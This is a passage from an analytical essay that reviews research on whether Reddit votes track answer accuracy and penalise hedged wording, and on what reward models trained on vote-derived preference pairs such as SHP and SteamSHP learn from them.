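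*Comparing the Quality of Patient Guidance on Dermatologic Care* (2025) reports a lower grade. A dermatologist and a dermatology resident graded the top-voted comments on 20 questions without photographs from subreddits for conditions such as eczema and acne. The comments averaged 2.60 out of 5 for accuracy, while answers to the same questions by ChatGPT 3.5, an early free version of the chatbot, averaged 4.63. The graders agreed only weakly about the Reddit comments, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact Reddit average means little.

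Earlier work was more favourable. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) examined 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit and two other websites. Doctors considered only 4 of 79 posts factually incorrect. All three illnesses are well documented, and a general question about diabetes is probably easier to answer than "what is this rash?".

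These figures are all error rates, and an error rate for top-voted comments alone can't show whether votes track accuracy. Suppose 69% of the top comments in the skincare study were right. If only 40% of the lower-voted comments were right, the votes favored accurate comments. If 69% were right, the votes gave no information about accuracy, and if 80% were right, the votes favored inaccurate comments. The dermatologists graded no lower-voted comments, so their results are consistent with all three possibilities.

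### Experts choosing between two human answers

A better test asks experts to compare two answers to the same question, one with many votes and one with fewer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, using questions from explainlikeimfive and AskHistorians. They hired 13 people through a freelancing website, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. The experts read both answers, chose the better one and explained why in a paragraph.

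| Field | Experts | Pairs | Choices that favoured the higher-voted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% |

Averaged across the seven fields, votes agreed with the experts 62.4% of the time. We would expect 50% if votes were unrelated to quality, and perfect agreement wasn't possible because the experts agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. So the votes appear to contain some information about quality, but much less than a second expert's opinion would.

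With 65 pairs, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three quarters. The figures for single fields are even less reliable. The 60% for law comes from one person's choices in ten cases, on questions from a forum for simple explanations. It is weak evidence about r/legaladvice, which supplies 23,287 pairs in SHP and where a good answer may depend on which state the person lives in.

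The experts also judged which answer was better overall, not which was more accurate. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of their written explanations from a related task, in which one of the two answers came from a language model. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of them, but they most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to follow. Some of the 62.4% may therefore reflect a preference for clear writing that experts and voters share.

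Length could also explain the agreement between votes and experts. Across the human and model-written pairs together, picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rate for votes, because the pairs were different, but it shows that an agreement rate in the sixties proves little. If voters also prefer longer answers, they could agree with experts without noticing any errors.

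Judges preferred answers from the best version of OpenAI's WebGPT to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that these judges were not experts and that only one person judged each pair. They argue that such judges can't reliably assess correctness in fields they don't know. In their written explanations, WebGPT's judges mentioned accuracy about half as often as the experts did, and they were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail.

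The result was a milestone for language models in 2021, and it showed that a top-voted Reddit answer was not hard to improve on. It is not direct evidence on whether votes track accuracy, because the study didn't compare higher-voted answers with lower-voted ones. Xu's experts compared highly upvoted answers with those of GPT-3, a model of the same generation, and chose GPT-3's answer 90% of the time in economics and law, but only 24% of the time in history. This may be partly because the history answers on Reddit were much longer and more detailed than those in other fields.

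### Code that works and proofs that convince

Votes should be more likely to track accuracy in programming, because readers can run an answer before they vote on it. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) examined answers containing security-related code on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network. The researchers sorted similar examples into 953 groups and labelled each example as secure or insecure, which gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

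The insecure answers had higher scores, but they also averaged about twice as many views (36,508 against 18,713), which may account for much of the difference. Even so, if voters had been good at spotting insecure code, the extra viewers should have brought extra downvotes. The researchers concluded that users can't tell secure choices from insecure ones by community feedback.

Testing an answer helps only if the test reveals the fault. A baker who follows bad advice about oven temperature can see that the loaf is flat, but code that encrypts a password badly still runs and appears to work. Reputation wasn't a dependable guide in the security study either, since 34% of the posts by highly reputable "trusted users" were insecure. Someone can earn a high reputation by answering questions about web design while knowing little about encryption.

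Researchers can also separate approval from correctness in mathematics. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of about 13,000 answers on Mathematics Stack Exchange the questioners had accepted. They had a language model write programs that checked, for example, whether formulas were correct. They also had a language model grade the answers against written criteria, such as whether every step followed from the last and whether the argument was brief and clear.

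Given one accepted and one unaccepted answer at random, the correctness programs would rank the accepted one higher at most 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The written criteria would do so 65 to 66% of the time. One explanation is that questioners care more about clarity than correctness. Another is that most answers on a mathematics site are correct, so correctness can't separate the accepted ones from the rest. The programs may also have measured correctness poorly, because a mathematical argument written in ordinary sentences is hard to check automatically. Some of the written criteria, such as having no hidden assumptions, are also about correctness, so a better check might have found a stronger link between correctness and acceptance.

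One person decides acceptance, so the result applies only indirectly to votes. It is still a reason not to assume that approval tracks correctness wherever correct answers exist.

### What moderators contribute

Stanford's documentation for SHP warns that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one. It adds that most comments don't cite sources, except on askhistorians, where moderators are strict and expect citations. But it reports no test of whether the preferred comments on askhistorians are more accurate than the others.

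Xu's history pairs come closest to such a test. The three historians preferred the higher-voted answer in 12 of 15 judgments, and they agreed with each other more than experts did in any other field with several judges. But the judgments cover only five questions. Xu and colleagues had trouble finding more history questions with answers of moderate length, and the questions they used to compare people with GPT-3 had only one answer each on the subreddit.

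That shortage may result from strict moderation, which can affect accuracy without affecting how people vote. Imagine a thread with ten answers, four of them right. If moderators delete the six wrong answers and readers then vote at random, the top answer is certain to be right. That helps readers, but any preference pair from the thread contains two correct answers, so its label carries no information about accuracy. The reward model can learn only from other differences between the answers, such as length, clarity or tone.

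The most reliable forums could therefore produce the least useful labels for teaching accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested this with SHP, and the effect would be weaker than in the example because real moderators miss some errors. Still, the claim that a forum's top answers are good and the claim that its votes track accuracy need separate evidence.

Moderators can also leave errors alone on purpose. The skincare subreddits that Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues studied asked users to report harmful advice, but not advice that was "well-intended but incorrect". That left other commenters and voters to correct those comments. Many commenters flagged their limits by starting with "NAD", short for "not a doctor".

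Moderators on r/science verify expertise instead of checking each answer. Once they have confirmed a user's degree or academic post, the user can display it next to their name. Jones, Colusso and colleagues (2019), in *r/science*, classified 2,056 comments on 100 posts from 2016. The 32 comments that questioned a study's methods had a mean score of 94.9, compared with 9.0 for the 350 that supplied further information and 5.4 for the 150 that joked. A few very popular comments could have produced a mean that high, and the researchers didn't assess whether the critics were right. Still, voters seem to have rewarded criticism at least some of the time, and did not reward jokes especially well.

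### When votes should be informative

The theorem and the studies suggest four conditions under which higher-scored answers should be more accurate. Researchers haven't properly tested any of them, which would require comparing how well votes track accuracy on forums that meet the condition and on forums that don't.

| Condition | Why it should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can check the answer, and a check would expose the error | Votes favour the accurate answer more than half the time | Indirect. Insecure code outscored secure code on Stack Overflow, where running it wouldn't reveal the flaw |
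| Voters know the subject | Fewer voters share a popular misconception | Untested. Xu and colleagues recruited expert judges, but the original voters could have been anyone |
| Moderators remove errors | Top answers become more accurate, although votes may not become more informative | Five pairs of history answers |
| Voters judge independently | Early mistakes don't spread | Tausczik and Cupani studied hidden scores, but not their effect on accuracy |

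Even if a forum attracts expert voters, their votes may not track accuracy. Spangher and colleagues compared the features of academic papers that predict citations with those that predict prizes. Citations come from a crowd of researchers and prizes from small panels of experts. The two sets of features agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.47), so experts acting as a crowd may value different things from experts asked to pick the best work.

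SHP's forums meet these conditions to very different degrees. Cooking and baking supply about a quarter of its pairs, and readers could in principle test those answers, though most probably vote before trying them. Advice on law, medicine, pets and human resources makes up another 11%. Readers usually can't check that advice, and the person who asked may not find out for months whether it was right. On askdocs, moderators verify some of the physicians who answer, but anyone can vote.

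A further 19% of the pairs come from changemyview, where people argue about opinions, and asksciencefiction, where people discuss the facts of fictional worlds. Many of these comments involve no real-world fact for votes to track. Their labels can still record which comment readers found more persuasive or entertaining, and a reward model trained on all 18 forums learns from them alongside labels for comments about medicine and law.

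## Whether voters mark down hedged answers

The argument's third premise needs to be that hedged comments get fewer votes than other comments even when their content is just as good. This can be confused with the claim that hedged comments get fewer votes, regardless of content. Researchers have some evidence for that claim, though the effects are small and one well-known study points the other way. The premise the argument needs is much harder to test.

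### Tentative wording in 11 million posts

The largest study, *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits from May to September 2020. It covered the posts that open threads, not the answers beneath them. It examined which features of a post's wording change its chance of getting a high score. It also looked at awards and "gold", which other users had to pay for.

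The researchers chose the 100 subreddits where users had given the most gold. They counted a post as high-scoring if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. For each of these posts, they drew three from the bottom half, from the same subreddit and day. They left out the quarter in between so that the two groups would differ clearly in score. That gave them about 813,000 posts for the score analysis, 283,000 for awards and 54,000 for gold.

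Established authors may both hedge less and collect more votes, so the researchers also controlled for who was posting. They recorded the age of each author's account and two weeks of the author's earlier activity, including how often the author posted, how often those posts were removed, and what scores they got. Using only this information, the researchers trained a model to estimate each post's chance of success, then divided each subreddit's posts into ten groups by that estimate. The main analysis compared posts within these groups and adjusted for the date and hour of posting.

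The measure of hedging came from LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists. Its "tentative" list includes "maybe" and "perhaps", and a post's score is the percentage of its words on that list. The analysis covered more than 100 features of the text at once, so the estimate for tentative words holds the other features, such as readability and toxicity, constant.

Wording that was one standard deviation more tentative was associated with an odds ratio of 0.97 for a high score. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a post with a 25% chance of a high score has odds of 0.333. Multiplying by 0.97 gives 0.323, which is a 24.4% chance. A post three standard deviations more tentative than the first would still have a 23.3% chance. The table applies the same calculation to some of the study's other results.

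| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, if otherwise 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Framing as a broad discussion, not a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Ease of reading | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Adverbs such as "very" and "really" | 1.05 | 25.9% |
| Tentative words | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Conjunctions such as "and" and "whereas" | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| Questions, as a share of sentences | 0.71 | 19.1% |

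On the model's logarithmic scale, the effect of readability is eleven times as large as that of tentative wording, and the penalty for conjunctions is almost three times as large. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom half probably makes every effect look larger than it would across all posts.

The odds ratio for awards was 0.98. Goyal and colleagues report no significant effect of tentative wording on gold, but gold was so rare that an effect of this size would have been hard to detect. They also found no sign that voters treat hedges from new users differently from those of established users.

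LIWC's separate list of certainty words, such as "always" and "never", is not among the significant predictors of a high score. This is more consistent with a small penalty for hedging than with a reward for strengtheners. The evidence from adverbs is mixed. Adverbs such as "really" can strengthen a claim, and adverbs raised scores slightly but lowered the chance of an award.

### What the causal reading assumes

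Goyal and colleagues describe these effects as causal, assuming that any differences in wording that remain after the controls are unrelated to everything else that affects votes. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

The condition could fail for hedges. Suppose two players with similar accounts and past scores post about an update to a game. One has spent the evening testing it, and the other is guessing and writes "maybe" three times. If the guesser's post gets fewer votes, readers may have disliked the tone, or they may have found the post less useful. None of the controls measures what an author knows about the subject of a particular post.

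The researchers found that an unmeasured influence could eliminate their key effects only if it explained more than 15% of the variation left over by the other variables. The strongest influence they measured explained about 12%. But they add that a weaker influence could eliminate their more fragile findings. The effect of tentative words is probably one of these, because its odds ratio is close to 1 and passed only the loosest of the paper's three significance thresholds. The results as a whole were fairly stable. When the researchers split the period into two parts and repeated the analysis, the effects in the two parts correlated at 0.76.

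People vote on posts and answers for different reasons, which is the more serious problem here. A post can be a news story, a joke, a picture or a plea for help, and readers upvote it partly because they want to see the topic discussed. The study didn't analyse images, though it included r/Minecraft and r/PrequelMemes, where a post's image may matter more than its text. Someone on r/askbaking with a collapsed loaf needs an explanation, and voters there may welcome "it's probably the yeast" even if they would scroll past a tentative post.

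The study therefore makes it plausible that Reddit users slightly disfavour tentative wording, but it can't establish how they treat hedged answers. The effect it found on posts is also too small to make much difference in a vote between two comments. If the same odds ratio applied there, an answer one standard deviation more tentative than the other would win 49.2% of the time instead of 50%.

### Definitive answers in Reddit comment pairs

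*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it used pairs of Reddit comments. The researchers examined seven preference datasets to find what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, without deciding beforehand what to look for. The Reddit pairs came from SHP-2. The researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, and they took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit.

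The researchers first turned each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one comment's embedding from the other's to capture how the two differed. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to rebuild each of these differences from 32 features, using about four at a time. To find out what a feature stood for, the researchers showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked for a short description. They tested the description on 300 other pairs and discarded it if it didn't fit. Finally, they measured how well each feature predicted the winning comment, holding the difference in word count constant.

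The Reddit feature "gives a definitive answer" was active in 12% of pairs and raised the predicted win rate by 8 percentage points. The researchers shuffled the order of the comments in each pair, so if the effect is symmetrical, the more definitive comment won about 54% of the time and the less definitive one about 46%. This gap was much smaller than the 31 points for concise, direct advice and larger than the 3 points for answering with a joke.

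This effect isn't directly comparable to the one for posts, though it looks larger. The 8 points come from comparing pairs in which one comment is more definitive with pairs in which the other is, while the odds ratio of 0.97 is for a shift of one standard deviation. Movva and colleagues also looked only at decisive wins and didn't adjust for who wrote the comments or when.

The feature may cover hedges ("it's probably the yeast"), conditions ("it depends on your flour"), and requests for more information ("how long did you knead it?"), since none of these gives a definitive answer. Other results suggest that voters don't object to caution as such. Comments with cautionary and corrective advice won as often as those without it, but suggesting cautious alternatives instead of a specific product or a bold step lowered the win rate by 4 points.

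Raters also don't always prefer definitive answers. In PRISM, another of the seven datasets, recruited annotators rated chatbot replies on contentious topics, and asserting a definitive opinion lowered a reply's win rate by 8 points.

The study can't separate tone from accuracy, partly because Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. They did so because correctness might dominate the labels on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This was sensible for studying taste, but it removed many of the questions on which someone could have checked whether the definitive comments were also more often right. They present the features as correlates of people's choices, not causes, and point out that a model can learn a feature either way.

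### Hedges in arguments that changed someone's mind

Evidence from changemyview, one of SHP's 18 subreddits, suggests the opposite. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) found that replies that earned a delta contained more hedges than similar replies to the same post that didn't.

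The researchers had considered that a hedge could either signal a weak argument or soften the tone and make the argument easier to accept. Their result supports the second possibility, at least for this audience. Someone who has just published an opinion may resist "you're wrong about this" but listen to "it could be that you're overlooking something".

However, successful replies were also longer, and a longer reply has more room for hedges. A reply that answers the poster's reasoning point by point could use "might" five times and win because it is thorough. We can't tell from a count of hedges whether a reply won for that reason or because it was polite.

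A delta also differs from a vote because it comes from the one person whose opinion is being challenged, and the hedges are addressed to that person. Everyone else in the thread can vote, and many of them may already agree with the reply and enjoy seeing it put bluntly. SHP labels its changemyview pairs by votes, so a reply could win the delta and still be the rejected comment in a preference pair. Still, the finding rules out a simple version of the third premise, that hedging puts off every Reddit reader in every situation.

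### When listeners trust a confident speaker

Psychology experiments help explain why hedged answers might lose votes in some forums and not in others. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied how people judge advisers who differ in confidence and accuracy. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, and participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record if the adviser sounded confident.

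Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. People found confident witnesses more believable until they learned that a witness had made a mistake. The mistake then hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the detail than if they had expressed doubt about it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Participants seemed to judge whether they could rely on a witness's confidence. Similarly, a few confident errors by the imaginary agent Marvin worsened the later decisions of the people who played 50 rounds with it.

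Reddit voters are usually like the participants who had no record to consult. They don't know the commenter, they vote in a second, and they haven't yet tried the advice. The experiments suggest that a confident tone will help under those conditions. It should help less where another member soon posts a correction, or where regulars recognise a username and remember its past mistakes. SHP's 18 forums vary in both respects, so a single average could hide a sizeable penalty for hedging in some forums and no penalty in others.

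These experiments measured belief and influence. Upvoting is a looser kind of approval. A reader may believe the confident comment but still upvote the hedged one for its honesty or detail.

### What a hedge count measures

Most large studies of hedging count words because 11 million posts are too many to read. Word lists flag some confident answers as hedged and miss some hedged ones. "You might want to check your oven" contains a hedge, but the writer may be certain that the oven is the problem and just be polite. "I've never baked rye in my life" warns the reader without using any of the usual hedging words, as does "NAD" ("not a doctor") on the skincare forums.

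In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) collected people's judgments of how certain scientific findings sounded and compared them with the hedges in the text. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.55, so a count of hedges accounts for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in how certain a sentence sounds to readers.

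The study of posts may therefore underestimate the penalty. If the tentative word list has the same correlation with how unsure a post sounds, and whatever else it measures has no effect on votes, the true effect of sounding unsure is the measured effect divided by 0.55 on the log scale. The odds ratio would then be about 0.95 instead of 0.97. The penalty would still be smaller than the one for conjunctions.

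The correction depends on assumptions that may not hold. Science writing has its own conventions, so the correlation might be higher or lower in Reddit posts. More importantly, the other things the word list picks up may well affect votes. If readers reward politeness, polite uses of "might" offset some of the penalty for uses that express doubt, and the true penalty is larger than 0.95 implies. If tentative words are common in rambling posts that readers dislike for other reasons, the true penalty is smaller.

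Language models let researchers replace word lists with descriptions. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had a model compare each text with five others and propose features as yes-or-no statements. Their system merges duplicates, drops features found in fewer than 5% of texts, and keeps those that best help a second model predict the original text. A statement such as "the writer is unsure of the cause" would cover both "maybe it's the yeast" and "I've never baked rye in my life", but not the polite "you might want to".

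The selection rule picks features that help reconstruct the text, whether or not readers care about them. If it picked hedging for SHP, that would show that Reddit comments differ noticeably in how much they hedge. To find out whether voters respond to hedging, researchers would still have to compare it with the comments' scores.

### How hedged answers can lose a fair vote

Even if better measurement confirmed that hedged answers score lower, that wouldn't show that voters are biased against hedging, because people who hedge may be wrong more often.

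In a hypothetical forum, plain answers are right 80% of the time and hedged answers 50% of the time. Voters compare one plain answer with one hedged answer, and whether one is right doesn't depend on the other. They ignore tone, always choosing the correct answer if there is exactly one and tossing a coin otherwise.

| Plain answer | Hedged answer | Share of pairs | Plain answer's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
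| Right | Wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 0% |
| Right | Right | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% | 5% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **65%** |

Plain answers win 65% of the pairs, although no voter has any preference about wording. If p is the share of plain answers that are right and q the share of hedged answers, the general formula is:

plain answer's win rate = 1/2 + (p − q) / 2

Real voters make mistakes. If they choose the right answer with probability a when only one is right, the formula becomes:

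plain answer's win rate = 1/2 + (p − q) × (a − 1/2)

Perfect voters have a = 1, which gives the first formula again. Voters who can't tell right from wrong have a = 1/2, so the plain answer wins half the time, no matter how large the gap in accuracy. A difference in accuracy can therefore explain the losses of hedged answers only to the extent that voters can detect it.

By the formula, if voters were perfect, an accuracy gap of just 8 percentage points would produce the 54% win rate for definitive comments. For fallible voters, two figures from earlier sections can serve as rough inputs. Sadi and colleagues found that language models' unhedged answers were right about 24 points more often than their hedged ones. Xu and colleagues found that votes agreed with experts about which answer was better 62% of the time. With those values, unhedged answers would win about 53% of pairs even if voters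 had no bias against hedging.

The inputs come from different settings, and neither measures the quantity the formula needs for the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed. Those pairs were mostly about matters of judgment, where "better supported" would have to replace "right". But the calculation shows that an ordinary difference in quality could account for most of the effect.

By the same reasoning, an even split doesn't prove that voters are fair. On a forum with many specialists, hedged answers might be more accurate, because specialists know the exceptions. If hedged answers there were right 80% of the time and plain ones 60%, perfect and impartial voters would give plain answers only 40% of the wins. If plain answers won 50% instead, that would mean voters were marking down hedged answers.

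### Voters who use hedges as a clue

A third possibility, between impartial and biased voters, is a voter who can't judge the content and reasons that people who hedge are usually less sure of their facts. This reasoning is sound in the imaginary forum, because a voter who always chooses the plain answer picks a correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 65% for one who tosses a coin.

If every voter followed that rule, plain answers would win every pair, including the 40% in which both answers are right and the 10% in which only the hedged one is. The labels would then contain the strongest possible hedge penalty, even though none of these voters dislikes hedging and each is making sensible use of limited information.

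Whether to call this bias is partly a question of terminology. The voter's reason for penalizing a hedge makes no difference to a reward model, because the label doesn't record it, but it does help predict where the penalty will appear. Voters who treat hedges as a clue to an answer's quality should penalize them mainly when they can't check the answer, as on legaladvice, and much less when they can judge the content directly. Voters who simply dislike a tentative tone should penalize it everywhere.

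### Comparing answers of equal correctness

To find out whether voters penalize hedging itself, researchers would have to compare hedged and plain answers in pairs where both are right or both are wrong. If plain answers won more than 50% of these pairs, the difference would have to come from the wording or something correlated with it.

A study of this kind could use existing Reddit threads. The researchers would choose questions with checkable answers and have experts grade the comments. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone skews how many errors annotators notice, so the experts should see the comments without their hedges and strengtheners. Other readers would judge how sure each original comment sounds, which avoids the faults of word lists. The researchers would then pair hedged comments with plain ones that are equally correct and compare their votes, allowing for length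 and posting time. Pairing strengthened comments with plain ones in the same way would show whether voters also reward words like "definitely".

The study would need about 1,200 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 34,000 if the penalty were as small as the one for tentative posts. Xu and colleagues had 65 pairs and didn't sort them by hedging.

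Even matched pairs leave some doubt about whether hedging itself affects votes, because two correct answers can differ in clarity, detail or usefulness, and people who know a subject well may both hedge less and explain better. The cleanest comparison would show a random half of voters an answer with "I think" and the other half the same answer without it. Goyal and colleagues decided against such experiments on Reddit because manipulating what users write would be unethical or make the setting unrealistic. Researchers could run one with volunteers on an imitation forum, although people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than people scrolling on a phone.

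Nobody appears to have run either version on vote data. The study of posts has no measure of correctness, the study of comment pairs filtered out most of the questions that have a correct answer, and the deltas on changemyview record whether an argument persuaded one person. Researchers have held the content fixed in tests of reward models, which are easier to experiment on than voters, but they mostly tested models that learned from paid raters.

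## What a reward model can learn from vote-derived pairs

The label on a vote-derived pair records which answer voters preferred but not why, so a reward model learns whichever features of the text help predict the label. Whether it learns to penalize hedging depends on how predictable votes are and how much hedging helps to predict them.

### How well reward models predict votes

Stanford released SteamSHP, its reward model trained partly on SHP, in two sizes. The larger version has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and picks the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The version with 780 million parameters is right in 72.0%, so nearly quadrupling the size adds less than one percentage point. No model could get every pair right, because timing, herding and luck decide some of them.

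These figures reflect crowdworkers' choices as well as Reddit votes. Both versions were also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies, and ATYUN's *SteamSHP-XL*, a copy of the larger model's documentation, describes the test data as a combination of the two sources. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* reports that the smaller version was trained on 125,000 pairs. From SHP, the developers kept only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and no more than five per post, but they did not filter Anthropic's roughly 43,000 pairs this way. Crowdworkers may therefore have supplied up to a third of the training labels, although at least 87% of the test pairs came from Reddit.

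This mixture makes SteamSHP a poor test of what reward models learn about hedging from votes. Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a reply's win rate by 14 percentage points. If SteamSHP penalizes hedges, it could have learned to do so from the crowdworkers' labels rather than from Reddit votes.

Stanford also reports that a comparable model trained on SHP alone is right 72 to 73% of the time overall and 65 to 80% on individual subreddits. The smaller SteamSHP shows a similar spread, with 66.6% on askbaking and 79.6% on legaladvice. Perhaps voters who can't check legal advice rely more on cues in the text, which a model can also learn. But the votes on legaladvice may simply be more lopsided, and lopsided pairs are easier to predict.

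A model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, such as when it is trained on askculinary and tested on askcarguys. Stanford gives this example but doesn't report how poor the results are. If voters everywhere penalized hedges equally, the model's penalty for hedging should carry over. The poor transfer suggests that much of what else it learned is specific to a forum, such as which cooking methods the regulars approve of. A small general penalty for hedging could still exist despite the poor transfer, since it would add little accuracy on any forum.

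Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes alone, using their filtered Reddit pairs. It scored 0.833 at predicting the labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their models trained on four datasets of chatbot replies scored between 0.716 and 0.789. The Reddit labels may have been easier to predict because the researchers kept only decisive wins. A simple model using only their 32 features, including giving a definitive answer, scored 0.717 on the Reddit pairs. Its improvement over chance was about 65% of the full reward model's, so fairly simple features account for much of what a model can learn from these votes.

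SteamSHP compares two responses, but training a language model requires a score for one. To get that score, Stanford NLP compares the response with a single full stop and uses the probability that the response wins. Almost any response beats a full stop, so most scores fall between 0.8 and 1. In the documentation's example, someone has 50 pounds of unwanted limes, and the suggestion to freeze the juice and zest scores 0.86. Ranking responses by these separate scores, instead of comparing them directly, lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

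### Measuring usable information

Accuracy doesn't show which features of the text a model relies on. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) investigates this for SHP by measuring usable information, which is how much an input helps a given model family predict the label, in bits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced the concept and illustrated it with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, these messages contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them can't use it.

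Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the idea to whole datasets. A dataset is difficult for a model family if its inputs contain little usable information about the labels. The definition is:

usable information = H(label) − H(label | input)

Here H is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) for the best model in the family. Researchers estimate it by training one copy of a model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then comparing the two copies on pairs that were not used to train either one.

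In SHP, each position holds the preferred comment about half the time, so the model with the blank gives each label a probability of 0.5, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose the model with the text gives one comment a 0.7 probability of winning. If that comment won, the uncertainty is −log₂(0.7), or 0.51 bits, a gain of 0.49 bits over the model with the blank. If it lost, the uncertainty is −log₂(0.3), or 1.74 bits, a loss of 0.74 bits. A model that makes only such predictions and is right 70% of the time gains an average of 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74, or about 0.12 bits per pair.

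Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this much in SHP's full text, using T5-base, a small language model. The last column of the table gives their results, converted in the same way into the accuracy of a calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair.

| What the model can use | Usable information (bits) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 | 70% |
| Difference in word count | 0.066 | 65% |
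| Full text after repeating the shorter comment until the lengths match | 0.031 | 60% |
| Average rarity of the words | 0.006 | 55% |

The difference in word count between two comments is about as informative as a predictor that is right 65% of the time. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the difference in length provided only 0.037 bits of information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length is a stronger artefact in web data than in crowdworkers' choices.

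The average of 0.006 bits for word rarity is below the 0.01 that the researchers treat as negligible, but the estimates differ between forums. Rarity exceeded the threshold on askscience and askcarguys. On another subreddit the estimate was −0.086, so the model did worse with the feature than with a blank input. True usable information can't be negative, because the best model could always ignore the input. The error in that estimate was therefore larger than the effect of length across SHP, so results for single forums should be treated with caution.

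### Why the figures can't be subtracted

Zhang and colleagues directly measured the information that the text adds to the word counts and found 0.069 bits. Subtracting 0.066 from 0.117 to estimate the information in everything except length gives only 0.051 bits.

*Conditional probing (2021)* explains the difference between the two calculations. Subtraction compares a model that has only the text with one that has only the word counts. In the direct measurement, both models have the word counts and only one also has the text, so the result measures only what the text adds to the word counts.

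Two features can predict votes for the same reason. Suppose thorough comments win votes and are both longer and less hedged. Length and hedging would then each help predict votes, but hedging would add little to a prediction that already used length. Adding their separate figures would count the effect of thoroughness twice.

A feature can also make information easier to use. The word counts provide 0.066 bits and the text adds 0.069, for a total of 0.135, more than the text alone provides. The text already contains the information in the word counts, but a small model may be bad at counting. Part of this difference could be error. When the researchers gave the model both the equal-length text and the original, the total was only 0.104 bits, less than the original alone provided. With perfect training, extra input couldn't lower the total.

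### How length can hide or imitate a hedge penalty

Suppose that being the longer comment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, and being the hedged one subtracts 0.4. On a forum where the longer comment is also the hedged one, that comment wins with log-odds of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or about 60% of the time, so hedging appears to help even though voters penalize it.

On another forum, the hedged comments are one-line guesses such as "maybe the yeast?" and the plain ones are long explanations. Voters there don't care about hedging. Even so, the plain comment wins 69% of the time (log-odds of 0.8), which looks like a hedge penalty.

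A reward model can separate the effects of hedging and length if the data contain enough short hedged comments and long unhedged ones. If hedging and length nearly always occur together, the labels can't show which one voters responded to, and the model may reward or penalize the wrong feature when it scores new text.

Statistical controls have the same limitation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyses 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, labelled by crowdworkers instead of voters. The researchers estimated the effects of 24 features together, but two, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, were hard to tell apart. They warn that the estimates of these two features' individual effects may be unreliable. The same could happen with hedging and length in vote data.

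### Running the same test on hedges

Nobody appears to have measured the usable information in SHP's hedges, but Zhang and colleagues' method would work. They suggest using language models to identify features, such as humour, that a simple program can't detect. A language model could likewise rate how sure each comment sounds. Researchers would then train one model on the difference in word count and another on the differences in both word count and rating. The second model's improvement over the first in predicting the preferred comment would measure the usable information that hedging adds beyond length.

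If researchers also gave both models expert grades for correctness, the remaining advantage would measure how much hedging helps predict votes among comments of the same length and correctness. They shouldn't equalize lengths by repeating the shorter comment, because that would also repeat any hedges in it, so five copies of "maybe it's the yeast" would count as five hedges.

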